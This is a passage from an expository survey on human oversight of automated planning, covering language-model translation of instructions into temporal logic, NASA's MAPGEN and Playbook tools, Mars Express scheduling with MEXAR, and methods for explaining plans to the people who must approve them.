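Sometimes a person knows something that the planner's model has no variable for. Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, tested whether people could pass on such knowledge without changing the model. Their 24 participants, more than half of whom had a computing qualification, directed several simulated drones that photographed vessels at sea, visited friendly sites and delivered supplies. In each of six tasks, a participant saw the planner's plan and then received new information. One update reported fog in two cells of the map, where photographs would probably fail. The planner's model had no variable for fog, so the planner could not act on an instruction to avoid it. Participants drew up a better plan by hand and wrote, in ordinary English, what they would tell the planner.

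The researchers translated these statements into preferences over time, and the planner produced new plans. A separate model, which did include the new information, scored each plan. It gave 20 points for each goal or preference met and 10 for each requested ordering, and subtracted 1 for each action.

On average, the new plans scored 10.2 percent higher than the originals and 8.2 percent lower than the best possible plans. The participant's knowledge did not improve the plan in nine of the 144 cases. It made the plan worse in only one of those, because the participant had misunderstood the update. The planner took 55 seconds on average to produce the new plans, compared with less than one second for the originals.

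Singh and colleagues distinguish control constraints, which dictate a drone's moves, from declarative constraints, which state a property of the plan and leave the moves to the planner. Participants wrote 32 control and 112 declarative constraints. In the fog task, many had planned by hand to take the photograph three cells from the drone's next stop. But most had specified only where the planner should not take it, and the planner found a clear spot one cell away. In a task with a hostile, armed vessel, the plans participants made by hand scored higher than the planner's because their constraints hadn't directed the drones as they intended.

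That freedom can also produce plans that users don't recognise as their own, and Singh and colleagues warn that this may damage trust. Their evidence is weak. The plans differed more from the participants' own in the last three tasks, where declarative constraints were more common, but those tasks also differed in content from the first three.

The original plans were a weak baseline because the planner made them without the update. More importantly, the researchers wrote all the formal constraints themselves, which took an average of 30 minutes for a set of six tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people have useful knowledge to add, but it provides no evidence that they could encode it as formal constraints. Participants also never saw the plans their words produced. Singh and colleagues believe that seeing the plans would have let people correct the constraints that failed.

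### Translation by language models

Language models can now do much of this encoding. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, compared translators on three sets of instructions, counting a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. These are the error rates of two large models and of the researchers' own small translator:

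| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands among numbered places and objects | 9.0% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| Sentences with complex, nested conditions | 26.0% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| Commands for a rover in a mine | 2.8% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

The small translator runs on a cheap single-board computer, so a robot can use it without a network. For errands and mine commands, it answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. Every formula is well formed, but the translator can't express a request that the questions don't cover. The mine rover's error rates are probably low in large part because its language is narrow, with 36 fixed terms and eleven families of instruction. A language model also paraphrased the test commands, and real operators may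 phrase theirs less predictably.

Requirements from real projects are harder to control. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 from software specifications and had six models translate each one five times. Depending on the model, 63 to 83 percent of formulas were right on the first attempt. The models included GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may do better. Of 137 recorded errors, only two were syntax errors. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

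One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. A typical wrong translation, with *a* for an automatic mode, *e* and *h* for the special conditions and *p* for permission to override, was:

G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

When *e* or *h* holds, the "if" half is false and the formula is automatically true, so a system that permits the override at those times still satisfies the formula. The sunset formula failed for the same reason. This formula is missing the ban itself, such as G ((e ∨ h) → ¬p). Only 17 percent of the translations of this requirement were right.

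Such errors carry over into plans. In 2025, Huang and colleagues added a one-sentence constraint to standard planning problems, and the performance of four language models fell by about half, whether the models planned by themselves or translated the problem for a separate planner. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found none in which the rate of errors in meaning was below 10 percent for open-ended tasks. The mine rover's results don't contradict this, because the rover handles only a fixed set of tasks.

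### Checks on the translation

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that after a mistranslation, the planner optimises for the wrong task. Its plan may still look entirely competent, so the team has to check the formula before planning starts.

Software can do the simplest checks. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests whether a formula has correct syntax, can be satisfied, and is non-trivial, which excludes formulas that are true whatever happens. These tests take little computation and are worth running every time, but the drive formula passes all three. Sometimes the original sentence is so unclear that only the person who wrote it can repair it. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports one English test requirement so garbled that its meaning remained unclear even beside the reference formula.

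Another check is to translate the instruction several times and take a vote, as a system called SELP does, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). Voting should remove occasional errors, but not errors that most translations share. Four of the six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested never translated the override requirement correctly in five attempts. Five faithful translations of the drive instruction would all agree, so a vote would not change the result.

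Having a person read the formula is a weak check. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people sets of formal constraints and asked whether these would always produce a winning plan in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. They tended to accept constraints that allowed a loss, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy somewhat, but presenting the constraints as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Newcomb and Ochoa reasonably suggest pairing each formula with an explanation and a timeline diagram, but they did not test this on non-experts.

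People may do better at judging examples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that shows the user possible courses of events, and the user labels each one acceptable or not. Each label eliminates the candidate formulas that are inconsistent with it. An operator who saw the rover finish the afternoon with 25 percent would reject that plan, which would eliminate the drive formula and the sunset formula and leave the longer one. The method works only if the right formula is among the candidates and the user labels correctly. But it can also expose an instruction that was wrong to begin with, which checking the translation alone cannot do.

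A team without such software can do a simple version by hand. Before using a constraint, the team shows the person who asked for it one plan that it only just allows and one that it only just forbids. Once in use, a constraint may need another look if it has never ruled anything out or if operators keep rejecting plans that satisfy it.

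## Building the plan together

Once people have stated their goals and constraints, they and the software have to produce a plan. A person can press a button and receive a finished plan, assemble one piece by piece while software enforces the rules, or choose among several finished plans. The method affects how soon the plan is ready and how good it is. It may also affect how well the person understands the plan, which matters because somebody usually has to defend or approve it.

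Much of the experience with shared planning in real missions comes from two NASA tools. Ground staff used MAPGEN to plan each day's activities for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, and astronauts have used Playbook to schedule their own work.

### A planning day for two Mars rovers

Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, and their team made a new plan for each rover every sol. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, 2005) reports that waiting for the latest data from Mars and still sending the commands on time left the team 19.5 hours for all the work on the ground.

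The team began the day by using data from the previous sol to assess the rover's condition and surroundings. Scientists chose their observations for the next sol with a longer-term plan in mind. Because they had only a rough idea of the available resources at this point, the process encouraged them to request more than the rover could do, so that no capacity would go to waste.

The team then added engineering requests, such as a test of one heater's behavior. A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner, the human planner, took over using MAPGEN. Requests not yet in the plan were kept in a list called the hopper. The human planner usually moved them into the plan a few at a time, and MAPGEN looked for start times that satisfied every constraint. It also added any supporting activities, such as having the rover's computer on for a drive.

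The scientists requested more activities than the rover's resources allowed, so the plan could not include them all. MAPGEN limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority, and dropped any activity it could not place within that limit. This kept the software fast, but a dropped activity might still have fitted in the plan. A human planner who wants to keep one should try placing it by hand before telling the scientists that there is no room.

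As the plan grew, the human planner dragged activities to other times, changed them, or sent them back to the hopper. MAPGEN's display came from an older tool, APGEN, which could simulate a plan and report problems but couldn't help fix them. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. A tool without active enforcement lets a person drag the picture to 11:00 and then shows a warning, whereas MAPGEN stops the picture at 10:30. If a permitted edit conflicts with other activities, the software moves those as well.

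The human planner then presented the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, if all went well, accepted it with minor changes. The team turned the approved plan into sequences of low-level commands, validated them and sent them to the rover. Unlike the planner aboard Perseverance, MAPGEN ran only on the ground, so its plans went to Mars only after approval at the meeting.

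### How one edit narrows the others

MAPGEN shows one start time for each activity, but it also calculates the whole range of times at which the activity could start. It does this with a structure that researchers call a simple temporal network. Each constraint in the network links two points in time, *i* and *j*, and limits the gap between them:

*a* ≤ *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ ≤ *b*

The rover with the cold camera has three activities. Let *w*, *p* and *s* be the minutes at which it starts warming the camera, taking the picture and sending it. Suppose also that the camera stays warm enough for 15 minutes after warming ends. The constraints are:

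- *w* ≥ 0, because the plan starts at minute 0.
- 40 ≤ *p* − *w* ≤ 55, because warming takes 40 minutes and the camera then cools.
- *s* − *p* ≥ 10, because taking the picture takes 10 minutes.
- *s* ≤ 70, because sending takes 20 minutes and the orbiter disappears at minute 90.

Working forwards gives the earliest start times, which are minute 0 for warming, 40 for the picture and 50 for sending. Working backwards from the orbiter's departure gives the latest, which are 20, 60 and 70. Suppose a scientist then points out that a shadow will cover the rock until minute 58, and the human planner drags the picture to that minute.

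| Activity | Permitted start before the edit | Shown start | Permitted start after the edit | New start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm the camera | 0–20 | 0 | 3–18 | 3 |
| Take the picture | 40–60 | 40 | 58 | 58 |
| Send the picture | 50–70 | 50 | 68–70 | 68 |

The edit leaves only two minutes of slack for sending. It also rules out warming the camera at minute 0, because the camera would be too cold again by minute 58. If the human planner had tried to drag the picture to minute 65, it would have stopped at minute 60.

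Every start time in a permitted range belongs to at least one valid schedule, but choosing a time for one activity can rule out times for another. Before the edit, warming could start at minute 20 or the picture could start at minute 40, but no valid schedule included both. The software therefore has to recalculate the ranges after each choice. This is much easier than planning in general, and it is fast enough, even for large networks, that the display can respond while a person is still dragging.

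The same arithmetic can identify impossible requests. Suppose the team requires a wait of at least 35 minutes between the start of the picture and the start of sending. The earliest time for sending becomes 0 + 40 + 35 = 75, which is too late. An algorithm can find the conflict by adding the limits around a loop: 70 − 35 − 40 − 0 = −5. The negative total means the constraints require five more minutes than are available. Removing any one of the four constraints would resolve the conflict. Planning researchers call such a set of conflicting constraints a nogood.

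Some rules don't fit this form. A flight rule may forbid the rover to move its arm while driving, so the arm can move either before or after the drive. The network can't represent an "either … or", so the planner picks an order that nobody asked for and adds it as a constraint. If a drive runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the arm starts work at 10:40, dragging the start of the drive to 10:20 pushes the arm's work to 10:50. To put the arm first, the human planner needs a different command, the "super-move". According to Bresina and colleagues, it removes the dragged activity from the plan and has the planner put it back as close as possible to the chosen time. If that fails, the plan stays as it was.

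A person trying to change a plan needs to know where each constraint came from. Flight rules protect the rover and scientists' constraints protect their observations, so changing either requires someone's agreement. An ordering that the planner picked arbitrarily can be changed without anyone's agreement. A display that shows all three alike will make the plan look more rigid than it is.

### Why the planner changes as little as possible

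After the edit, warming could start anywhere from minute 3 to minute 18. MAPGEN would choose minute 3 because it is closest to the old start. A planner that started everything as late as possible would choose minute 18 for warming and minute 70 for sending. That schedule is also valid, but it moves those two activities by 38 minutes in total instead of 21, and the human planner would see no reason for the extra change.

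To limit changes, MAPGEN keeps a reference schedule, which it updates as the plan evolves, and looks for a valid plan close to it. Bresina and colleagues considered this the key to making the automation feel natural. MAPGEN keeps a person's edits unless they violate a constraint or the person revises them. Small changes should also make the plan easier to check, since someone who already understands most of it can concentrate on what changed. The reference schedule doesn't have to be valid, so a human planner can sketch rough times for activities still in the hopper and have the software turn the sketch into a working plan.

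The method favours small changes but doesn't guarantee them, and MAPGEN's users wanted a way to stop the software from changing chosen parts of a plan. It can also leave a team with a mediocre plan, because a much better one may be very different from the current one. A team using such a tool should review a list of everything that moved after each automated step. It can also occasionally build a new plan from the same requests, to check whether many small edits have led it away from a better one.

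### What the human planners delegated

MAPGEN offered three main planning commands:

| Command | What the person chooses | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing beyond the requests, constraints and priorities | Which requests fit, and when |
| Plan selected goals | Which requests to add next | Their times |
| Place selected goals | One activity and its approximate time | The nearest valid time it can find |

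"Plan all" worked well by its own standard, producing plans with nearly as many observations as possible, but human planners rarely used it. The plans had no intuitive structure, so they were hard to explain at the approval meeting, and they often ignored preferences that nobody had encoded. Early user tests had already suggested that people couldn't analyse a fully automatic plan in the time available.

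"Plan selected goals" was more popular. Adding requests in small groups eventually led to a similar plan, but the human planner could understand and adjust each part as it was added. This also kept a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which is useful when an open-ended discussion may run up against a fixed deadline.

The human planners let the tool enforce constraints and do much of the search for start times. They still decided what to add next and whether the plan was good, including which cuts would hurt the scientists least, whether the rover's energy use over the day looked acceptable, and how difficult the plan would be to turn into commands. Bresina and colleagues thought it infeasible to encode all of these judgements. Their account comes from the tool's developers and doesn't count how often people used each command, but developers have little reason to make up users' lack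 of interest in their most automated feature.

The evidence for benefits is weaker. Ai-Chang and colleagues claim that MAPGEN let engineers build more complex plans, with more science, in less time than they could have without it, but they give no figures and describe no comparison with other planning methods. Bresina and Morris (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, report that staff were still using MAPGEN after more than two years of operations, and that lessons from it influenced the design of a system for the next rover mission. This suggests the tool was useful but doesn't show how much science it added.

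### What MAPGEN lacked

For Bresina and colleagues, the clearest lesson was that the software needed to explain itself better, especially when it couldn't do what a person asked. It could produce a nogood like the one in the camera example, and human planners found these useful when they edited the scientists' constraints. But a nogood from planning could contain hundreds of constraints, many from the internal steps of activities or from orderings the software had chosen. Only the developers used these long nogoods, for debugging. They later found ways to compress them about tenfold, but that would still leave 30 constraints out of 300, so a usable explanation has to do more than shorten the list.

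Human planners also had no good way to express preferences about time. They could require a measurement to take place between 10:00 and 15:00, but couldn't say that closer to noon was better. They could require three pictures of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but couldn't ask for the widest possible spacing. Instead, they tightened and relaxed hard constraints until they got an acceptable plan, which took too long.

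Planning software that accepts preferences from several people needs a way to combine them. Suppose one plan satisfies two scientists' preferences at 9 and 3 out of 10, and another satisfies them at 5 and 5. Adding the scores favours the first plan, while judging each plan by its lowest score favours the second. Bresina and colleagues were working on several such methods for MAPGEN. The choice of method is partly about fairness between scientists, so the science team should make it, or at least know which method the software uses.

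Human planners also complained that MAPGEN kept the plan valid at all times. Its calculations depended on that, but people sometimes wanted to work through an invalid plan on the way to a better one. The developers designed a way to switch rules off temporarily but never had the chance to build it. Planners would also have liked answers about trade-offs, such as what they would have to remove so that the rover could drive further, or which parts of a large panorama would fit.

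### Astronauts who schedule their own day

Because of the signal delay, a crew near Mars couldn't rely on Mission Control to change its schedule at short notice. In *Increasing Human Spaceflight Capabilities*, Marquez, Hillenius and Healy name intermittent contact and limited bandwidth as further reasons to let astronauts change their own timelines, which NASA calls self-scheduling. But astronauts have other jobs and far less practice at planning than ground planners do.

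Zheng, Shelat and Marquez (2023), in *Facilitating Crew-Computer Collaboration During Mixed-Initiative Space Mission Planning*, describe the help that Playbook gives them:

- **Violation markers** show in red which activities break a constraint, with a description in plain language.
- **No-go zones** shade the times at which the selected activity would break at least one constraint.
- **Suggested fixes** move activities to valid times, but only after the user chooses to apply them.
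- **Network move** shifts a whole group of linked activities together, within the limits of their shared constraints.

In the camera example before the edit, warming is at minute 0 and sending is at minute 50. If those two stay where they are, the picture can start only at minute 40, and every other start is in a no-go zone. A network move would let the user drag the picture anywhere from minute 40 to minute 60, because the other activities move too. An astronaut who saw only the no-go zones might wrongly conclude that the picture couldn't wait for better light.

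Playbook lets a user put an activity in a forbidden place and then marks the violation, while an ordinary move in MAPGEN stops at the limit of what is allowed. MAPGEN's users wanted to be able to break the rules temporarily, for instance while swapping two activities, and Playbook allows this. But an interrupted user can leave the timeline broken, so violations need to stay visible until somebody resolves them, and a plan with open violations shouldn't be executed without anyone noticing them.

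The first test in space took place on the International Space Station in 2017. *Lessons Learned from International Space Station Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test*, by Marquez, Hillenius and colleagues, describes five sessions in which one astronaut planned, rescheduled and carried out her own activities. The test showed that self-scheduling was possible in orbit, but the scheduling tool, Playbook, wasn't ready for the Station's complicated constraints. According to Zheng and colleagues, the astronaut tried to resolve a tangled series of violations within one day and couldn't. She said part of the problem was that she didn't understand the reasons for the constraints, which Playbook didn't explain at the time.

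Crews did better in analog missions, in which people on Earth live and work under some of the conditions of spaceflight. In NEEMO, a NASA programme in which crews live underwater, people with little training scheduled simulated spacewalks under many constraints while staying in touch with Mission Control. Analog crews produced plans that they could carry out and that contained no violations. Some of them had versions of Playbook with improvements prompted by the Station test, so better software may account for part of the difference, and the Station's problem was not necessarily harder.

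HERA is a sealed habitat on the ground in which crews of four simulate longer missions. Gale, Yashar and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed data from its 2016 missions in *Evaluation of Self Scheduling Exercises Completed by Analog Crewmembers* to study how crew members scheduled activities alone and as a team. The missions were designed to test whether Playbook supported self-scheduling and was easy to use, so this analysis is exploratory. It can suggest questions for experiments but can't settle whether scheduling alone or as a team works better.

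Some crew members in analog missions preferred not to schedule themselves at all, while others wanted to do it every day. Some found self-scheduling empowering, and some asked to create their own activities to protect their time from other demands. Many also moved activities on the timeline to show when they had actually finished them. This keeps the display up to date, but the software should store the original times separately if people want to compare the plan with what happened.

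### Laboratory studies of novice schedulers

The Station test led the Playbook team to run a laboratory study of what makes scheduling hard for beginners. In *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines*, Marquez, Edwards and colleagues (2021) had novices build spaceflight timelines of varying complexity. Each participant worked under several conditions, so the comparison didn't depend on differences in skill between groups. The researchers measured efficiency, effectiveness, workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will follow from it.

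Performance fell when there were many constraints, and the researchers suggest that future aids may have to target particular types of constraint. Zheng and colleagues conclude from this line of work that users can't plan successfully from simplified displays alone and need the software to identify and explain constraints clearly. For example, a grey zone shows an astronaut where an activity can't go, but not whether the reason is a safety rule or a scheduled meal.

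*Towards a Characterization of Scheduling Task Complexity* (2022) ranks scheduling problems by difficulty, using both people's performance and properties of the plans they produced. A reliable ranking would help divide authority, since Mission Control could leave the easier changes to the crew and prepare options for the harder ones in advance.

It is less certain whether the automated aids help. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues hypothesized that the aids reduce mental workload and free people to think about the quality of the schedule, but they were still collecting data on time, violations, usability, trust and workload. Marquez (2024) later reported a strong relationship between how usable people found the software and how much they trusted it. She takes this as a sign that good software can support autonomous crews. The relationship is also a reason for caution about oversight, because an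 interface can be just as convenient when the plan it shows is bad.

### Choosing among finished plans for Mars Express

Mars Express, a European spacecraft that has orbited Mars since around the start of 2004, needed a different kind of plan, one for sending its data to Earth. It can't point its instruments at Mars and its antenna at Earth at the same time, so it stores its data and sends them later. Its memory is divided into separate stores of fixed size, and when a store is full, new data overwrite the oldest. Human planners have to decide which stores to empty during each contact with Earth, so that no data are lost and scientists get them reasonably soon.

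*User Interaction with an Automated Solver* (Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues, 2004) describes MEXAR, a tool that does this automatically. The user picks one of two methods to produce a complete plan and can then run a third to improve it. Another screen, built mainly to demonstrate the idea to the European Space Agency, keeps every version in a branching history. A user can save a plan, improve it with different settings, go back to an earlier version, compare the delays in each version, and select the best. MEXAR's users judge whole plans, whereas MAPGEN's users judged one group of requests at a time.

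The researchers' displays showed the problem as well as the solution. One panel listed the planned observations over time, another showed how full each store would get, and a third showed the transmissions. A table beside them resembled the spreadsheets that the human planners already used. Cortellessa and colleagues say that these displays were instrumental in convincing agency staff that the software was solving exactly the problem they had.

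Four people tried the interface while thinking aloud. None was a mission planner, but all had experience with planning systems, and three had received training. They liked the graphical view and used the detailed table to check what they saw there. But the tool described its methods and settings so poorly that participants became confused and tended to select them at random. Although they formally controlled the search, these choices didn't reflect their judgment. A study of four people can't show how common this problem is, but a team can check for it in its own tools by asking users why they picked a setting.

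A successor was in regular use for the mission by 2006 (Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2006, *MEXAR2*). Members of the same group also ran controlled experiments on mixed-initiative problem solving. In *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Systems*, Cortellessa and Cesta (2006) used methods from experimental psychology to study when people prefer to solve a problem with the software rather than leave it to solve the problem alone, when they ask for explanations, and whether experts differ from other users.

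A related experiment by Cortellessa, Giuliani and colleagues, reported in *Key Issues in Interactive Problem Solving*, found that the effect of a problem's difficulty on people's choice depended on how expert they were. A tool with a fixed division of labour is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. The experiment also supported the expectation that people would turn to explanations more often when solving failed. This leaves a gap in oversight, because a plan that is valid but wrong doesn't look like a failure, and people may never ask for the explanation that would expose the mistake.

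### Whether builders are better at spotting bad plans

There is surprisingly little strong evidence that people who help build a plan understand it better and notice more of its faults, partly because researchers have usually studied other questions. In the 2005 volume edited by Ferguson and colleagues, Kirkpatrick and colleagues complained that the field lacked clear measures and standard experiments. They wrote that most studies aimed to show that mixed-initiative systems can be advantageous, but revealed little about when or by how much.

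Neither planning speed nor the number of violations in a finished plan is a good measure of human oversight. MAPGEN may have saved its users time, but someone who builds a plan quickly may also have examined it less. Software can find violations of stated constraints by itself, so people are most needed to catch faults that the planning model doesn't cover.

The best evidence for building plans together comes from MAPGEN. Planners had to defend their plans to critical colleagues, and found this easier when they had added requests in small groups. Working this way lets a planner see which requests competed for the same hour and which alternatives failed, neither of which appears in a finished plan. But a planner who can explain a plan may still miss its faults, and a good explanation can make a poor plan more persuasive.

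Other observations suggest that taking part isn't enough. The astronaut on the Space Station was rearranging her own day and still didn't understand the constraints, and the participants who chose MEXAR's settings at random were also taking part. In *The Path to Crew Autonomy*, Shyr, Edwards and colleagues (2021) compared novices' situation awareness when they scheduled and when they rescheduled, and found no significant difference. This evidence is only indirect, since people who reschedule also help to shape the plan, and the comparison measured awareness rather than the number of errors people found.

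People who build a plan may also be worse at catching some kinds of error in it. Somebody who forgot a preference while making the plan will probably forget it again while checking, however well they understand the plan. The approval meeting for the rovers guarded against this by bringing in people who had not built the plan and knew different things about the mission.

An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would randomly assign people to build a plan with the software, watch the software build it, or receive it finished. They would plant faults in the plans that the software couldn't detect, then count the faults people found and the false alarms they raised. All three groups would need the same amount of time with the plan, since builders might otherwise do better just because they had looked at it longer. A mission team could run a small version during training by altering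 one duration in the model and seeing whether the human planner or the colleagues at the meeting notice.

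## Explaining a plan to the person who must judge it

People who judge a plan often did not help build it. They can read what the machine will do and when, but they have to ask why the planner rejected other plans. The answers affect whether they accept the plan, change it or send it back.

### The questions overseers ask

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions that people put to a planner. The examples here are about the rover with the cold camera:

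| Question | Example | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Why do that? | Why warm the camera now? | The later action that depends on it |
| Why not something else? | Why not drive closer first? | What goes wrong in a plan that includes the drive |
| Why is your plan better than mine? | Why choose the faster plan if mine uses less charge? | The measure the planner used, and how both plans score on it |
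| Why can't you do that? | Why did you leave out my second picture? | The constraints that the request would break |
| Why replan now? | Nothing has failed yet, so why change the plan? | The condition that the plan relied on and that no longer holds |
| Why not replan? | Warming is 15 minutes late, so why carry on? | The slack that remains before the orbiter leaves |

Some of these answers are hard to see in the plan. Fox and colleagues describe an electricity network in which the planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this because demand during the evening peak, hours later, would be too high for anyone to reconfigure the network.

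Other answers are too obvious to help. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true of almost any action in a plan. In a short plan, anyone can see that the rover warms the camera in order to use it, so a person who asks about warming probably expected a different action. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people tend to ask "why" about a particular part of a plan, and "how" or "what" about the whole plan.

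A question about replanning may need an answer before anything visibly fails. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, an underwater robot detected at time 215 that it could no longer pass between two points on its route. Its software kept a list of the facts that later actions relied on, so it could identify the action that would fail, which wasn't due until time 401.

### From a question to a second plan

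To produce a contrastive explanation, software can turn the question into a new planning problem:

1. Identify the alternative in the question. "Why not drive closer first?" refers to a plan that includes the drive.
2. Add that alternative as a constraint and leave the rest of the problem unchanged.
3. Run the planner again.
4. Compare the two plans, or report that the planner found no second plan.

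For the cold camera, the second plan would end at minute 100, too late for the orbiter.

For a question about a decision partway through the plan, Fox and colleagues suggest running the plan up to that point, inserting the person's proposed action and planning again from the resulting state. But the planner may undo the inserted action, for example by having the rover drive to the viewpoint, drive straight back and continue as before. Forbidding a return to the earlier state helps only partly, because the planner can still rejoin the original plan a few steps later. The comparison then shows how much worse a detour makes the plan, which tells the person little about their own idea. Fox and colleagues therefore want people to be able to insert several actions, with an explanation after each.

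Comparing the plans also requires a measure. Many planners minimise a plan's total duration, called its makespan, while the person may care about energy or risk. A separate program, called a validator, can score both plans on the person's measure. If the original plan scores worse, the correct answer is that the planner was optimising something else. Fox and colleagues accept this as a valid explanation, but it may also show the person that the team gave the planner the wrong objective.

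### Two rovers and one rock

Fox and colleagues try the procedure on a problem from a planning competition. Two rovers have to sample a rock at waypoint 0, sample soil at waypoint 2, photograph a target and send all the results to a lander. The planner assigns the rock sample to Rover0 and everything else to Rover1, and the plan takes 53.003 time units.

Someone might ask why Rover0 takes the rock sample. Fox and colleagues call it naive to answer that Rover0 needs the sample in order to send the data later, because anyone can see that in such a short plan. They interpret the question as a request for an alternative and change the problem step by step:

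| Question | Change to the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't Rover1 sample the rock? | Rover0 may not sample it | Rover1 does everything, in 63.006 time units |
| Why does Rover1 do everything? | Rover0 must also do something | Rover0 drives to waypoint 0 and stops; the plan still takes 63.006 |
| The same question | Rover0 must also achieve one of the goals | The planner finds no plan |

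The first result supports the answer that not using Rover0 for the rock leads to a worse plan. Fox and colleagues admit that this isn't very satisfactory, since it doesn't explain why Rover1 ends up with all the work. They call the second result "also not entirely satisfactory". It shows that the planner found no good use for Rover0, but doesn't show why. The third improves the answer only slightly.

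The problem description contains the real reason. Sampling the rock is the only useful job Rover0 can do, because it can't reach the soil at waypoint 2 and only Rover1 carries a camera that works for the target. A person could check that explanation against a map and an equipment list, but would have to take "the planner finds no plan" on trust.

The timetables also contain a better answer to the first question than the totals. In the original plan, Rover0 sends its rock data while Rover1 is travelling to the soil. In the alternative, Rover1 sends the rock data last, after the photograph and the soil results, and this transmission adds the extra ten time units. A display that lines up the two plans could show this directly.

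The procedure wasn't fully automatic either. Fox and colleagues changed the problem by hand to require some action from Rover0, and a mistake in that step would produce an answer to a different question.

### When the person and the planner hold different models

A plan can look wrong to someone whose beliefs about the machine or its surroundings differ from the planner's model. Model reconciliation explains the plan by correcting those beliefs, and searches for the smallest correction that makes the plan look right.

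Suppose a scientist and the planner share the goal of driving to the nearer viewpoint if there is time. The scientist thinks the camera warms up in 10 minutes, but in the planner's model it takes 40. The scientist also thinks the battery is at 80 percent instead of 70, and that the minimum charge is 20 percent instead of 15. The scientist therefore expects a plan that includes the drive and takes 70 minutes. Correcting the warming time alone raises the total to 100 minutes, which is too long, so the drive is ruled out. The smallest explanation is therefore "warming takes 40 minutes", and it doesn't need to correct the two mistakes about the battery.

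Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, give the formal definition. Let *M* be the planner's model and *H* the person's idea of that model. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A plan π and an explanation *E*, which is a set of changes to *H*, must satisfy three conditions:

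- *C*(π, *M*) = *C*\*(*M*), so the plan is the best one in the planner's model.
- *H′* = *H* + *E*, so the explanation updates the person's model.
- *C*(π, *H′*) = *C*\*(*H′*), so the plan is also the best one in the updated model.

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest *E* that meets these conditions. The changes can concern the starting situation, the goal, or what an action requires, does or costs.

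This definition has a serious limitation for oversight, because every correction moves the person towards the planner's model, even if the person was right. If the heater does warm the camera in 10 minutes, the explanation replaces a true belief with a false one. However, the explanation states the belief on which the disagreement depends, so an engineer who knows the heater can object. A short explanation also leaves uncorrected any mistakes that do not affect the current plan, such as the scientist's belief about the battery, which may matter tomorrow.

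The method assumes that the software knows what the person believes and that the person can find the best plan in their own model. It can also be slow, because each candidate set of beliefs creates a new planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues tested six benchmark problems. With two differences between the models, none took longer than 46 seconds. With ten, the times ranged from 53 seconds to about 93 minutes.

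### Choosing a plan that people expect

Another way to deal with the mismatch is to change the plan. An explicable plan is one that a person would expect from the machine, and a planner can accept some extra cost to produce one. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, define it as the plan that minimises

*c*(π) + δ(π, π′)

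where *c*(π) is its cost and δ is its distance from π′, the plan the person expects. They estimate that distance from three comparisons, which cover the plans' actions, the way one action prepares for the next, and the sequence of states. The first comparison is one minus the number of shared actions divided by the number of different actions in the two plans together. The rover's three-action plan and the scientist's four-action plan share three actions out of four, so the distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

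The order of actions also matters. In Kulkarni and colleagues' driving simulation, a car that signals after changing lanes performs the same actions as one that signals before, so only the other comparisons can distinguish the two plans. The researchers had 20 licensed drivers label each action in the simulated plans as expected or not, and trained software to predict the scores. On 13 new problems, ten people scored the explicable plans higher than the lowest-cost plans. The explicable plan had a higher cost in seven of those problems.

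Sometimes the expected plan is also the safer one. A delivery robot in the same study could save a trip by carrying a drink and an electronic device on one tray, but people expected it to carry them separately, in case of a spill. The person's model included that risk, and the planner's model should include it too.

Chakraborti and colleagues combine this approach with model reconciliation. Their planner minimises

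|*E*| + α × (*C*(π, *M*) − *C*\*(*M*))

where |*E*| is the number of changes to explain, and α sets how much the extra cost of the plan counts. In their demonstration, a robot searches a damaged building for a commander whose map is out of date. It can clear some rubble and take a route close to the expected one, which requires one correction to the map. Or it can use a passage that the collapse has opened, which is cheaper but requires three corrections. A low α favours the rubble, and a higher one favours the passage.

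Their user study gives average values for three types of plan. For a map with exactly these values, the formula works out as follows:

| Plan | Changes to explain | Cost | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α |
| Expected | 0 | 16 | 10.5α |

The planner chooses the expected plan if α is below about 0.13, the lowest-cost one if it is above 0.5, and the balanced one in between.

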